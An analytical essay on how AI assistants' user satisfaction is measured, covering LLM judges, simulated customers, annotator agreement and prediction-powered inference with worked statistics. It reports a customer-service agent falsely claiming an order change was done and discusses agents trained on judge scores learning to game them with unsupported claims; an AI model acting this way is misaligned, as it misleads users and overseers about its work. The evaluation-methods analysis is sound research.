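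The benchmark then uses this evaluator to score new models' responses at 300 points in the recorded conversations. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and MiniMax M2.7 scored lowest. None of the original users rated these responses. PersTurnBench is in effect a static benchmark, with a scorer that the researchers checked against users' ratings. Wang and colleagues recommend it for screening models before a user study, and their evidence doesn't support using it for more than that.

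### Annotators who guess for the user

Many studies have no ratings from users. Their LLM judge predicts which system "the user" would prefer, and the researchers check its predictions against those of annotators. If the two agree, the researchers may describe the judge's scores as user satisfaction, even though neither the judge nor the annotators took part in the interactions.

*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* shows how this happens. Language models played users with different personalities who wanted to book a restaurant or hotel. In one condition, the assistant received no information about the user's personality. In another, it was told to adapt to the user's behaviour, and in a third, it received a description of the personality. Two LLM judges then compared the dialogues.

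The judges preferred the assistant that adapted to behaviour over the neutral one by 60% to 35%. The study presents this as evidence that adaptation makes users more satisfied, but acknowledges that no real user with the relevant personality rated the dialogues and calls the score "an observer judgment of presumed satisfaction".

The study was validated by the comparison described earlier, in which annotators agreed with the judges more often (59.0%) than with each other (47.4%). Some of the disagreement involved ties, which annotators chose in 22% of their ratings and the judges seldom chose. Without ties, annotators agreed with the judges 76.3% of the time and with each other 65.1% of the time.

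Noise in individual annotators' choices can explain why people agreed with a language model more than with each other. Suppose that each annotator independently picks the more popular of two answers with probability a. Two annotators then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². For this to equal 0.651, a must be about 0.775. A judge that always picked the more popular answer would therefore agree with a single annotator about 77.5% of the time. The actual judges did so 76.3% of the time.

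By this estimate, the judges predict annotators' opinions almost as well as possible, which makes them a cheap replacement for annotators. But if annotators systematically misread users, for example by preferring a chatty assistant that a hurried user would find tiresome, the judges will reproduce the mistake. To test the claim about users, researchers would have to ask people who had used the assistants, as Hayati and colleagues did in their study of professionals.

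### Satisfying conversations that failed

An LLM judge's scores can agree closely with annotators' scores and still be a poor measure of whether users got what they needed. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) examines this problem in a common method for choosing between versions of a customer service agent. Developers let simulated customers talk to each version, have an LLM judge score the transcripts, and release the version with the higher score.

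Three annotators rated 150 conversations on τ²-bench tasks, using a scale from 1 to 7. Two LLM judges did very well on the usual test of an LLM judge, which is agreement with human ratings. Their scores correlated with the annotators' satisfaction ratings at 0.846 and 0.827, while the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.85.

The researchers then compared the annotators' ratings with the benchmark's check of task success. They counted an average rating of 5 or more as satisfied.

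| | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated satisfied | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Rated lower | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

Annotators' satisfaction with a conversation did not help predict whether it had succeeded. The near-perfect match between the rates is partly luck, because with only 40 satisfied conversations, the true failure rate among them could be from about 42% to 72%. But the rank correlation between satisfaction and success over all 150 conversations was −0.15, which makes anything more than a very weak positive relation unlikely in this sample.

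In one conversation, a simulated customer named Yusuf Rossi wanted to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple shirt in size small. The agent reported that both modifications were complete, although one of the orders had never been changed. The customer ended the chat satisfied. The annotators gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, and the judge gave it 7.

### Why satisfaction and success came apart

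Part of the gap arises because the annotators were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics" and warned that an agent could feel great without solving the problem. They also saw only the messages, not the agent's actions in the database. The result shows that validating a judge against satisfaction ratings does not validate it as a judge of success. It is not evidence that the annotators rated poorly, because they did what the researchers asked.

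No actual customer rated these conversations either. A language model played every customer, and the annotators imagined how the service would have felt. A real customer in Yusuf Rossi's place might have been just as pleased at the end of the chat, but much less so when the wrong shirt arrived.

Other failures would have been obvious to a customer. The researchers deliberately weakened some versions of the agent, including one they cut off after six steps. It completed none of its tasks, yet the annotators gave it an average of 4.64, the second-highest of 12 versions. A customer whose chat stopped before the agent had done anything would probably have given a lower rating. So these results are poor evidence of how real customers' satisfaction relates to success.

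The simulated customers also had different personalities, from cooperative to impatient and rude. An LLM judge instructed to rate only how the conversation felt gave average ratings from 3.5 to 5.4, depending on the personality. These differences can hide a link between satisfaction and the agent's performance, because a success with a rude customer may feel worse than a failure with a polite one. Comparing only conversations with the same type of customer would remove this problem.

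Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar gap in maths tutoring, using human ratings from the existing SimulatorArena dataset. Of 31 conversations rated 8 or more out of 10, 12 had a wrong answer. One problem asked how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, then gave the total as 165 instead of 330. The conversation received a human rating of 10. The researchers don't compare the failure rate in these 31 conversations with the rate in all 50 they graded, so it's unclear whether the highly rated ones were more or less likely to be right.

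### Single conversations and whole agents

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that satisfaction carries "essentially no information about task success". This is too broad, because average satisfaction and success rate are strongly correlated across agents in their own data. For the 25 agent versions they tested, based on models from six providers, the published success rates and average scores from the satisfaction-only judge have a rank correlation of about 0.84.

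This is probably because more capable models are both more pleasant to deal with and more successful. The satisfaction-only judge can therefore separate a strong model from a weak one, even though its judgment of a single conversation poorly predicts whether the task succeeded. It is much less useful for comparing similar agents. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it ranked the less successful one higher about 30% of the time.

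Another LLM judge did better on single conversations. It was given the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and was told to consider company policy and whether the agent had resolved the task. Of the conversations it approved, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations in that test. Its ranking of the 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with their success rates. But it chose the less successful agent in 31% of close pairs, so the extra information didn't help with the comparisons that developers often face.

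### When the score becomes a reward

Developers can also train an agent on such a score. The agent then learns to produce whatever scores well, which may be only loosely related to what users want. In the T-shirt example, the agent got full marks for saying that it had changed the orders. If the reward depends only on the impression the agent gives, training would not favour an agent that makes the change over one that only says it did.

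A weak correlation limits how much users can gain. If a judge's scores and users' ratings have the same spread and a linear relation, then

expected gain in users' ratings = correlation × gain in the judge's score.

Given the correlation of 0.36 that Wang and colleagues report, choosing responses that the judge scores a full point higher would raise users' ratings by about a third of a point. This estimate is optimistic for training because an agent can learn to write responses unlike those the researchers used to check the judge. If the agent finds a style that the judge overrates, its score can rise while users' ratings stay the same or fall.

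The persona-guided study suggests what such a style might look like. For users playing the trait of openness, the judges preferred the assistant that knew the user's personality to the neutral one by 82% to 17%, but its truthfulness score fell from 4.56 to 3.95 out of 5. For extraverted users, it won by 73% to 26%, and truthfulness fell from 4.52 to 3.93. The same two judges scored truthfulness, marking an assistant down for claims that neither the database nor the dialogue supported. The researchers didn't train the assistants on these preferences, but a developer who did could reward enthusiastic restaurant descriptions that go beyond the facts.

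There is some direct evidence that training can widen the gap between LLM judges' scores and human ratings. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) trained a small model on social interactions that GPT-4 had rated highly, and found that LLM judges overestimated the abilities of models trained this way, compared with human annotators. Those annotators were also outsiders, so the comparison doesn't show how the models' conversation partners would have felt.

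The reward in *CollabBench* adds a second source of error, because its affective part measures how well each step suits the simulated player's profile. In one example, the agent tells an anxious player, "I completely understand your anxiety." A real anxious person might find this comforting or patronising, but the agent can learn only how well it scores against the profile.

Both *CollabBench* and CollabLLM include the task result in their rewards, so an agent can't score well just by being pleasant. But the part of the reward that represents the user's experience still depends on a simulated partner or an LLM judge. CollabLLM increased satisfaction among 201 real users, which shows that such a reward can work. Each new reward needs a similar test with people whose ratings weren't used in training.

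## How can a benchmark combine users' ratings with cheaper scores?

Users' ratings are scarce, while an LLM judge can score every session but may score them wrongly. A benchmark can combine the two by having the judge score every session, asking a random sample of users for ratings, and using those ratings to correct the judge's average. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the judge's average error. How much precision it adds depends on how closely the judge's scores follow users' ratings, and with the judges tested so far it adds little.

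### Correcting a judge's average

Suppose a company wants to know how satisfied users were, on average, over 10,200 sessions with its assistant. An LLM judge scores all of them. The company picks 200 sessions at random and asks those users for a rating, and for now assume that they all answer. Their average rating is 4.1. The judge's average for the same 200 sessions is 4.5, so the judge is about 0.4 points too generous. Its average for the other 10,000 sessions is 4.4, and the corrected estimate is

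4.4 + (4.1 − 4.5) = 4.0.

This is slightly below the users' own average of 4.1. The judge scored the 200 sessions a little higher than the rest, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly better sessions.

In general, let Y be a user's rating and F the judge's score, with n rated and N unrated sessions. The estimate is

(mean of F over the unrated sessions) + (mean of Y − F over the rated sessions),

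and its variance is

Var(F) / N + Var(Y − F) / n.

The first term is tiny when there are many unrated sessions. The second depends on how much the judge's error varies between sessions, so a judge that scored every session exactly one point too low would not make the estimate worse.

A judge whose errors vary a lot can make the estimate worse than the users' ratings alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge a weight w:

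(mean of Y over the rated sessions) + w × (mean of F over the unrated sessions − mean of F over the rated sessions).

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the simpler estimate above. The weight with the lowest variance is

w = Cov(Y, F) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(F)],

which reduces the variance to

(Var(Y) / n) × [1 − ρ² × N / (N + n)],

where ρ is the correlation between users' ratings and the judge's scores. With far more unrated than rated sessions, the factor in square brackets is about 1 − ρ².

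The next table continues the example for a weak judge and a strong one, assuming standard deviations of 1 for users' ratings and 0.8 for the judge's scores.

| | Correlation 0.38 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% margin, users' ratings alone | ±0.139 | ±0.139 |
| 95% margin, judge with a weight of 1 | ±0.142 | ±0.085 |
| 95% margin, judge with the best weight | ±0.128 | ±0.085 |
| Number of ratings that 200 are worth, with 10,000 unrated sessions | 233 | 537 |
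| Number of ratings that 200 are worth, with unlimited unrated sessions | 234 | 556 |

The judge's uncorrected average would have a margin of only ±0.016, but it would be about 0.4 points too high.

### What a judge is worth

The 0.38 is GPT-6 Astra's rank correlation on professionals' work sessions, so the formula gives only an approximate result. A judge with this correlation saves the company about 33 ratings. If a rating costs $2 and a judge's score costs one cent, scoring all 10,200 sessions costs $102 and saves $66 in ratings. The judge would save money overall only if its scores were cheaper or the company needed them anyway.

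Some judges in the previous section had correlations above 0.8, but these were with ratings from annotators who read the conversations, not from the users themselves. The correction moves the judge's average towards the opinion of whoever supplied the ratings. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), for example, describes the method for AI evaluation with an expert annotator's score as the ground truth. The corrected average then estimates how experts would rate all the outputs, which could differ from how users would rate them.

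The company also has to estimate the best weight from its few ratings. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the method relies heavily on this small sample even with unlimited unrated data. For normally distributed scores, the judge helps only if its correlation with users' ratings exceeds about 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.07 with 200 ratings but 0.24 with 20, so a benchmark with 20 ratings per agent could lose precision by using a weak judge.

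Benchmarks usually compare systems instead of estimating one average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) analyzes such comparisons for machine translation, where two systems can translate the same sentence. Each sentence then gives a difference between the two translations' human ratings and a difference between their automated scores. The share of human ratings that the automated score saves is about the squared correlation between these two differences. Gao and colleagues found that comparing systems on the same sentences was generally more efficient than giving them different ones.

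Live conversations rarely allow this, because a user who has moved her flight with one assistant has no reason to move it again with another. Each agent then needs its own sample of ratings and its own correction, and the variances of the two estimates add. With 200 ratings for each of two agents, the margin for the difference between them is ±0.20 without a judge, ±0.18 with the weak judge and ±0.12 with the strong one. The company could detect a difference of 0.15 points only with the strong judge.

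### Ratings from users of a coding agent

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, applied the method to people who used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their everyday work. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users. Each time the agent stopped working, the chat window invited the user to "rate the agent's performance" with one to five stars. Users rated 1,747 sessions, about 5% of the total, and the average rating was 4.07.

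The researchers trained several small models to predict the missing ratings from 15 features of each session. GPT-5-mini read the user's messages and supplied nine of the features, including the user's sentiment, the type of task and signs that the agent had misunderstood the request. The other six were the number of messages and five actions in git, the software developers use to track code changes. The best model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its predictions correlated at 0.29 with users' ratings of sessions it was not trained on.

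Three LLM judges that read the sessions directly had correlations with users' ratings of between 0.14 and 0.23. Their mean absolute errors were at least 1.70, compared with 1.02 for the forest, partly because they scored more harshly than users did. This harshness would not matter after correction. By the formula, the forest should reduce the variance by about 8% and the best LLM judge by about 5%.

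In four experiments, the researchers randomly assigned each conversation to one of two versions of the agent. The table shows the estimated change in satisfaction, with 95% intervals.

| Change to the agent | Users' ratings alone | Ratings and predictions | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) | 26% |
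| Showing users the agent's plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) | 65% |
| Different memory settings | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) | 5.5% |

The intervals became 39.5% narrower on average, which seems far too much for a correlation of 0.29. By the formula, that correlation should narrow them by only about 4%. An average narrowing of 39.5% would require a correlation of about 0.8. The 65% narrowing in the planning experiment would require 0.94, which is more than any predictor could reach if users' ratings had a reliability of 0.7.

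Chen and colleagues attribute the variation between experiments to how well the model explained each set of sessions. Another possibility is that the random forest was trained on the same ratings used to correct it. A random forest can nearly memorise its training data, so its errors on those sessions would be much smaller than on new ones, and the intervals would be too narrow. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) requires the predictor's training data to be independent of both the rated and the unrated sample, and this overlap would violate that assumption.

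The results for the other models fit this explanation. Logistic regression, which memorises much less, had a correlation of 0.24 and narrowed the intervals by only 3% to 6%, close to what the formula predicts. Predicting each session with a forest trained only on other sessions would show whether the explanation is correct.

The answer affects the study's conclusions, because two of the four results were statistically significant only after the researchers added the predictions. If the intervals had narrowed by only 4%, the comparison of the two Claude models would not have been significant, and the effect of showing the plan would have been borderline at best. Users' lower ratings for GPT-5 are significant without the predictions.

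### Where users and benchmarks disagreed

GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks the researchers chose for comparison, but users rated it lower overall. The researchers also matched each benchmark with users' ratings of similar tasks.

| Type of task | Users' ratings, Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | Benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing continuous integration (automatic tests of new code) | +24.1% | +28.9% |
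| Fixing issues in a codebase | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing underspecified issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

Users and benchmarks favoured different models on three of the seven types of task. The evidence is strongest for writing code from scratch. Some of these types may have had as few as 35 ratings. Judging by the interval for the whole experiment, 35 ratings per model would give a margin of about ±13 points, so the differences of 6 and 8 points could easily be chance.

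Chen and colleagues report a negative correlation between the two columns, given as −0.18 in a table and −0.11 in the text. However, the seven pairs of figures give a correlation of about +0.30. With so few pairs, none of these values is very informative. For the two Claude models, the reported correlation was 0.66.

### LLM-Rubric and who supplied its ratings

A better judge would make the correction more useful. One way to build such a judge is to ask a language model several specific questions and learn how the answers relate to satisfaction. *LLM-Rubric* does this for conversations about IT problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo answers nine questions about each conversation, including its naturalness, citations, conciseness and the user's overall satisfaction, and gives a probability for every possible answer. A small neural network then uses these probabilities to predict how a particular person would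 rate the conversation. The network has both weights shared by everyone and weights specific to that person.

For the training ratings, 24 professional annotators read 250 conversations in which a language model had played the user, and gave 741 sets of ratings as outsiders. For the main test, 13 of these annotators held 223 conversations with the assistants and then rated them. The test ratings are therefore first-person, although the annotators were working on assigned topics, not on their own IT problems.

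On these 223 conversations, the predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with participants' satisfaction, compared with 0.14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's direct answer to the satisfaction question. Without the person-specific weights, the correlation fell to 0.20. For a benchmark without earlier ratings from its users, the correlation would probably be closer to 0.20. At that level, combining 200 ratings with the predictions would give about the same precision as 208 ratings alone.

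When the researchers gave the network the participant's own answers to the other eight questions, the correlation rose to 0.72. Better answers to those questions from the language model could therefore raise it a good deal. But even participants' own answers about naturalness, citations and so on left some of the variation in satisfaction unexplained.

The reported errors suggest a much better judge than the correlations do. On the conversations with simulated users, the full method had a correlation of 0.40, but its root-mean-square error was also 0.40, about half the 0.82 for always predicting the average. These figures are inconsistent if they describe the same ratings, because predictions with a correlation of 0.40 must have an error of at least √(1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.92 times the ratings' standard deviation, or about 0.75 here. Calculating the correlation separately for each annotator might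 explain part of the discrepancy.

If the method really explained about three quarters of the variance, as the paper reports, 200 user ratings combined with its scores would give an estimate as precise as about 800 ratings alone. At a correlation of 0.35, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 228 ratings, so a benchmark's designers would need to know which figure is right.

### Why rescaling cannot fix a ranking

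Adding half a point to all of a judge's scores, or stretching them to match the spread of users' ratings, can make them look much more like users' ratings. Neither changes the order in which the judge ranks sessions, so rank correlations stay the same. This is also true of the adjustment that Züfle and colleagues proposed.

Rescaling or shifting the judge's scores doesn't improve the corrected average either. If the company doubles all of them, the best weight halves and the estimate stays the same.

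A curved rescaling of the judge's scores can help a little. For example, users might rate sessions that the judge scores 2 and 3 about the same, but rate those it scores 5 much higher than those it scores 4. Bending the judge's scale to match will then raise the ordinary correlation. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) uses isotonic regression, a method of this kind, because human labels tended to follow such a curve. The rescaling still doesn't reorder the sessions, though it may create ties.

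A judge whose ranking is backwards can still help to estimate an average. Judge C's scores in the earlier example had a correlation of −1 with users' ratings, so their best weight is negative, and the squared correlation is 1, the same as for a perfect judge. But anyone who used Judge C's scores directly to find unhappy users would find the happiest ones instead.

### When users choose whether to rate

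In the example so far, all 200 users answered. In practice, most users ignore requests for ratings, and those who respond may differ from those who don't. Angelopoulos and colleagues require the rated and unrated data to come from the same distribution, and voluntary ratings can easily violate this requirement.

Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 users would rate their session 5 and the other 2,000 would rate it 2, so the true average is 4.4. If 4% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones respond, the company receives 320 fives and 200 twos, which average 3.85. The overall response rate is about 5%, as in the OpenHands study.

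The judge scores the rated sessions lower than the others, so the correction moves the average in the right direction. But if the chance of responding depends only on satisfaction, the correction removes only about ρ² of the error, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and users' ratings. A judge with a correlation of 0.38 would raise the estimate from 3.85 to 3.93, and one with a correlation of 0.8 would raise it to 4.20. With the weaker judge, the 95% margin would be about ±0.12, so the company's confidence interval would exclude the true average.

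The bias can also go in the opposite direction if enthusiastic users are more likely to respond. Chen and colleagues compared rated sessions with unrated ones and suggest that more talkative or engaged users may be more likely to give ratings. Agent failures and the sentiment of users' messages were similar in both groups, which is somewhat reassuring. But these features predict ratings only weakly, so satisfaction could still differ between the groups.

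Sessions can have unequal chances of being rated, as long as researchers know those chances. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) uses an estimator that divides each rated session's correction by the session's chance of selection. A session with a 10% chance counts ten times because it also represents nine similar sessions that nobody rated. This lets researchers collect more ratings where the judge is least reliable. When users decide whether to respond, researchers have to estimate the chances from the data they have, which fails if the decision depends on something that wasn't recorded.

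A better check is to pick a random sample of the users who ignored the request and try harder to reach them, for example by offering payment. If they are happier than the original respondents, the company can estimate by how much.

### New agents and single conversations

A correction measured on one assistant may be wrong for another. Suppose the judge scores the current assistant 0.4 points too high, but scores a new one that describes its work more confidently 0.9 points too high. If the company reuses the old correction, the new assistant's score will still be half a point too high.

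In the OpenHands data, users rated GPT-5 lower than Claude Sonnet 4, but a score based on complaints in their messages would have favoured GPT-5. GPT-5-mini found signs in users' messages that the agent had misunderstood the request in 28% of rated sessions with Claude Sonnet 4 and 18% of those with GPT-5. It also found fewer signs of incomplete work with GPT-5. GPT-5's users sent fewer messages (14 per session on average, compared with 19), so some may have given up without complaining.

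*LLM-Rubric* warns that the problem is worse when developers optimise an agent for the judge's score. Each new agent therefore needs new user ratings. Researchers cannot calculate a correction without them, and PersTurnBench has none for its models.

The correction also does little for single conversations. If the judge gives the airline traveller's conversation a 4, subtracting the judge's average error of 0.4 gives 3.6, but she rated it 2. Even the best linear adjustment of a judge with a correlation of 0.38 leaves a typical error only 7% smaller than the error from always guessing the average. Collecting more ratings makes the average more certain but gives the judge no more information about what annoyed one customer.

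### What a benchmark should report

Readers can't interpret a satisfaction score without knowing where the ratings came from. The table lists the main items, with the OpenHands study as an example.

| Item | In the OpenHands study | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who rated | People using the agent for their own coding | Outsiders and simulators may rate differently |
| When | Each time the agent stopped working | Users may not have tested the code yet |
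| On which item | "Rate the agent's performance", one to five stars | Performance and satisfaction are different questions |
| Response rate | About 5% of sessions | Those who respond may not be typical |
| Judge's correlation with ratings | 0.29 on sessions left out of training | It determines how much the judge can add |
| Task success | Only rough signs, such as whether anyone pushed code | Users can be satisfied with work that failed |

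The benchmark should report the response rate separately for each agent. If one agent annoys people so much that they leave before the rating request appears, its average rating will be too high. The benchmark should also calculate the correlation separately for each agent, because a judge's scores may distinguish strong agents from weak ones but not one agent's good sessions from its bad ones. Finally, it should publish the average of users' ratings alone alongside the corrected average, so that readers can see how much the judge's scores changed the result.

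Task success needs its own column because users' ratings can't replace it. In the OpenHands study, whether anyone pushed code had a correlation of only 0.12 with users' ratings. *LLM-Rubric* advises against making satisfaction the goal of dialogue system development, since an assistant can please its user with false information or harm someone outside the conversation. If one agent scores 4.4 for satisfaction and completes 60% of its tasks, while another scores 4.2 and completes 75%, a combined score would hide this tradeoff. An airline might reasonably prefer the second agent, and a company that makes an entertainment chatbot might prefer the first.
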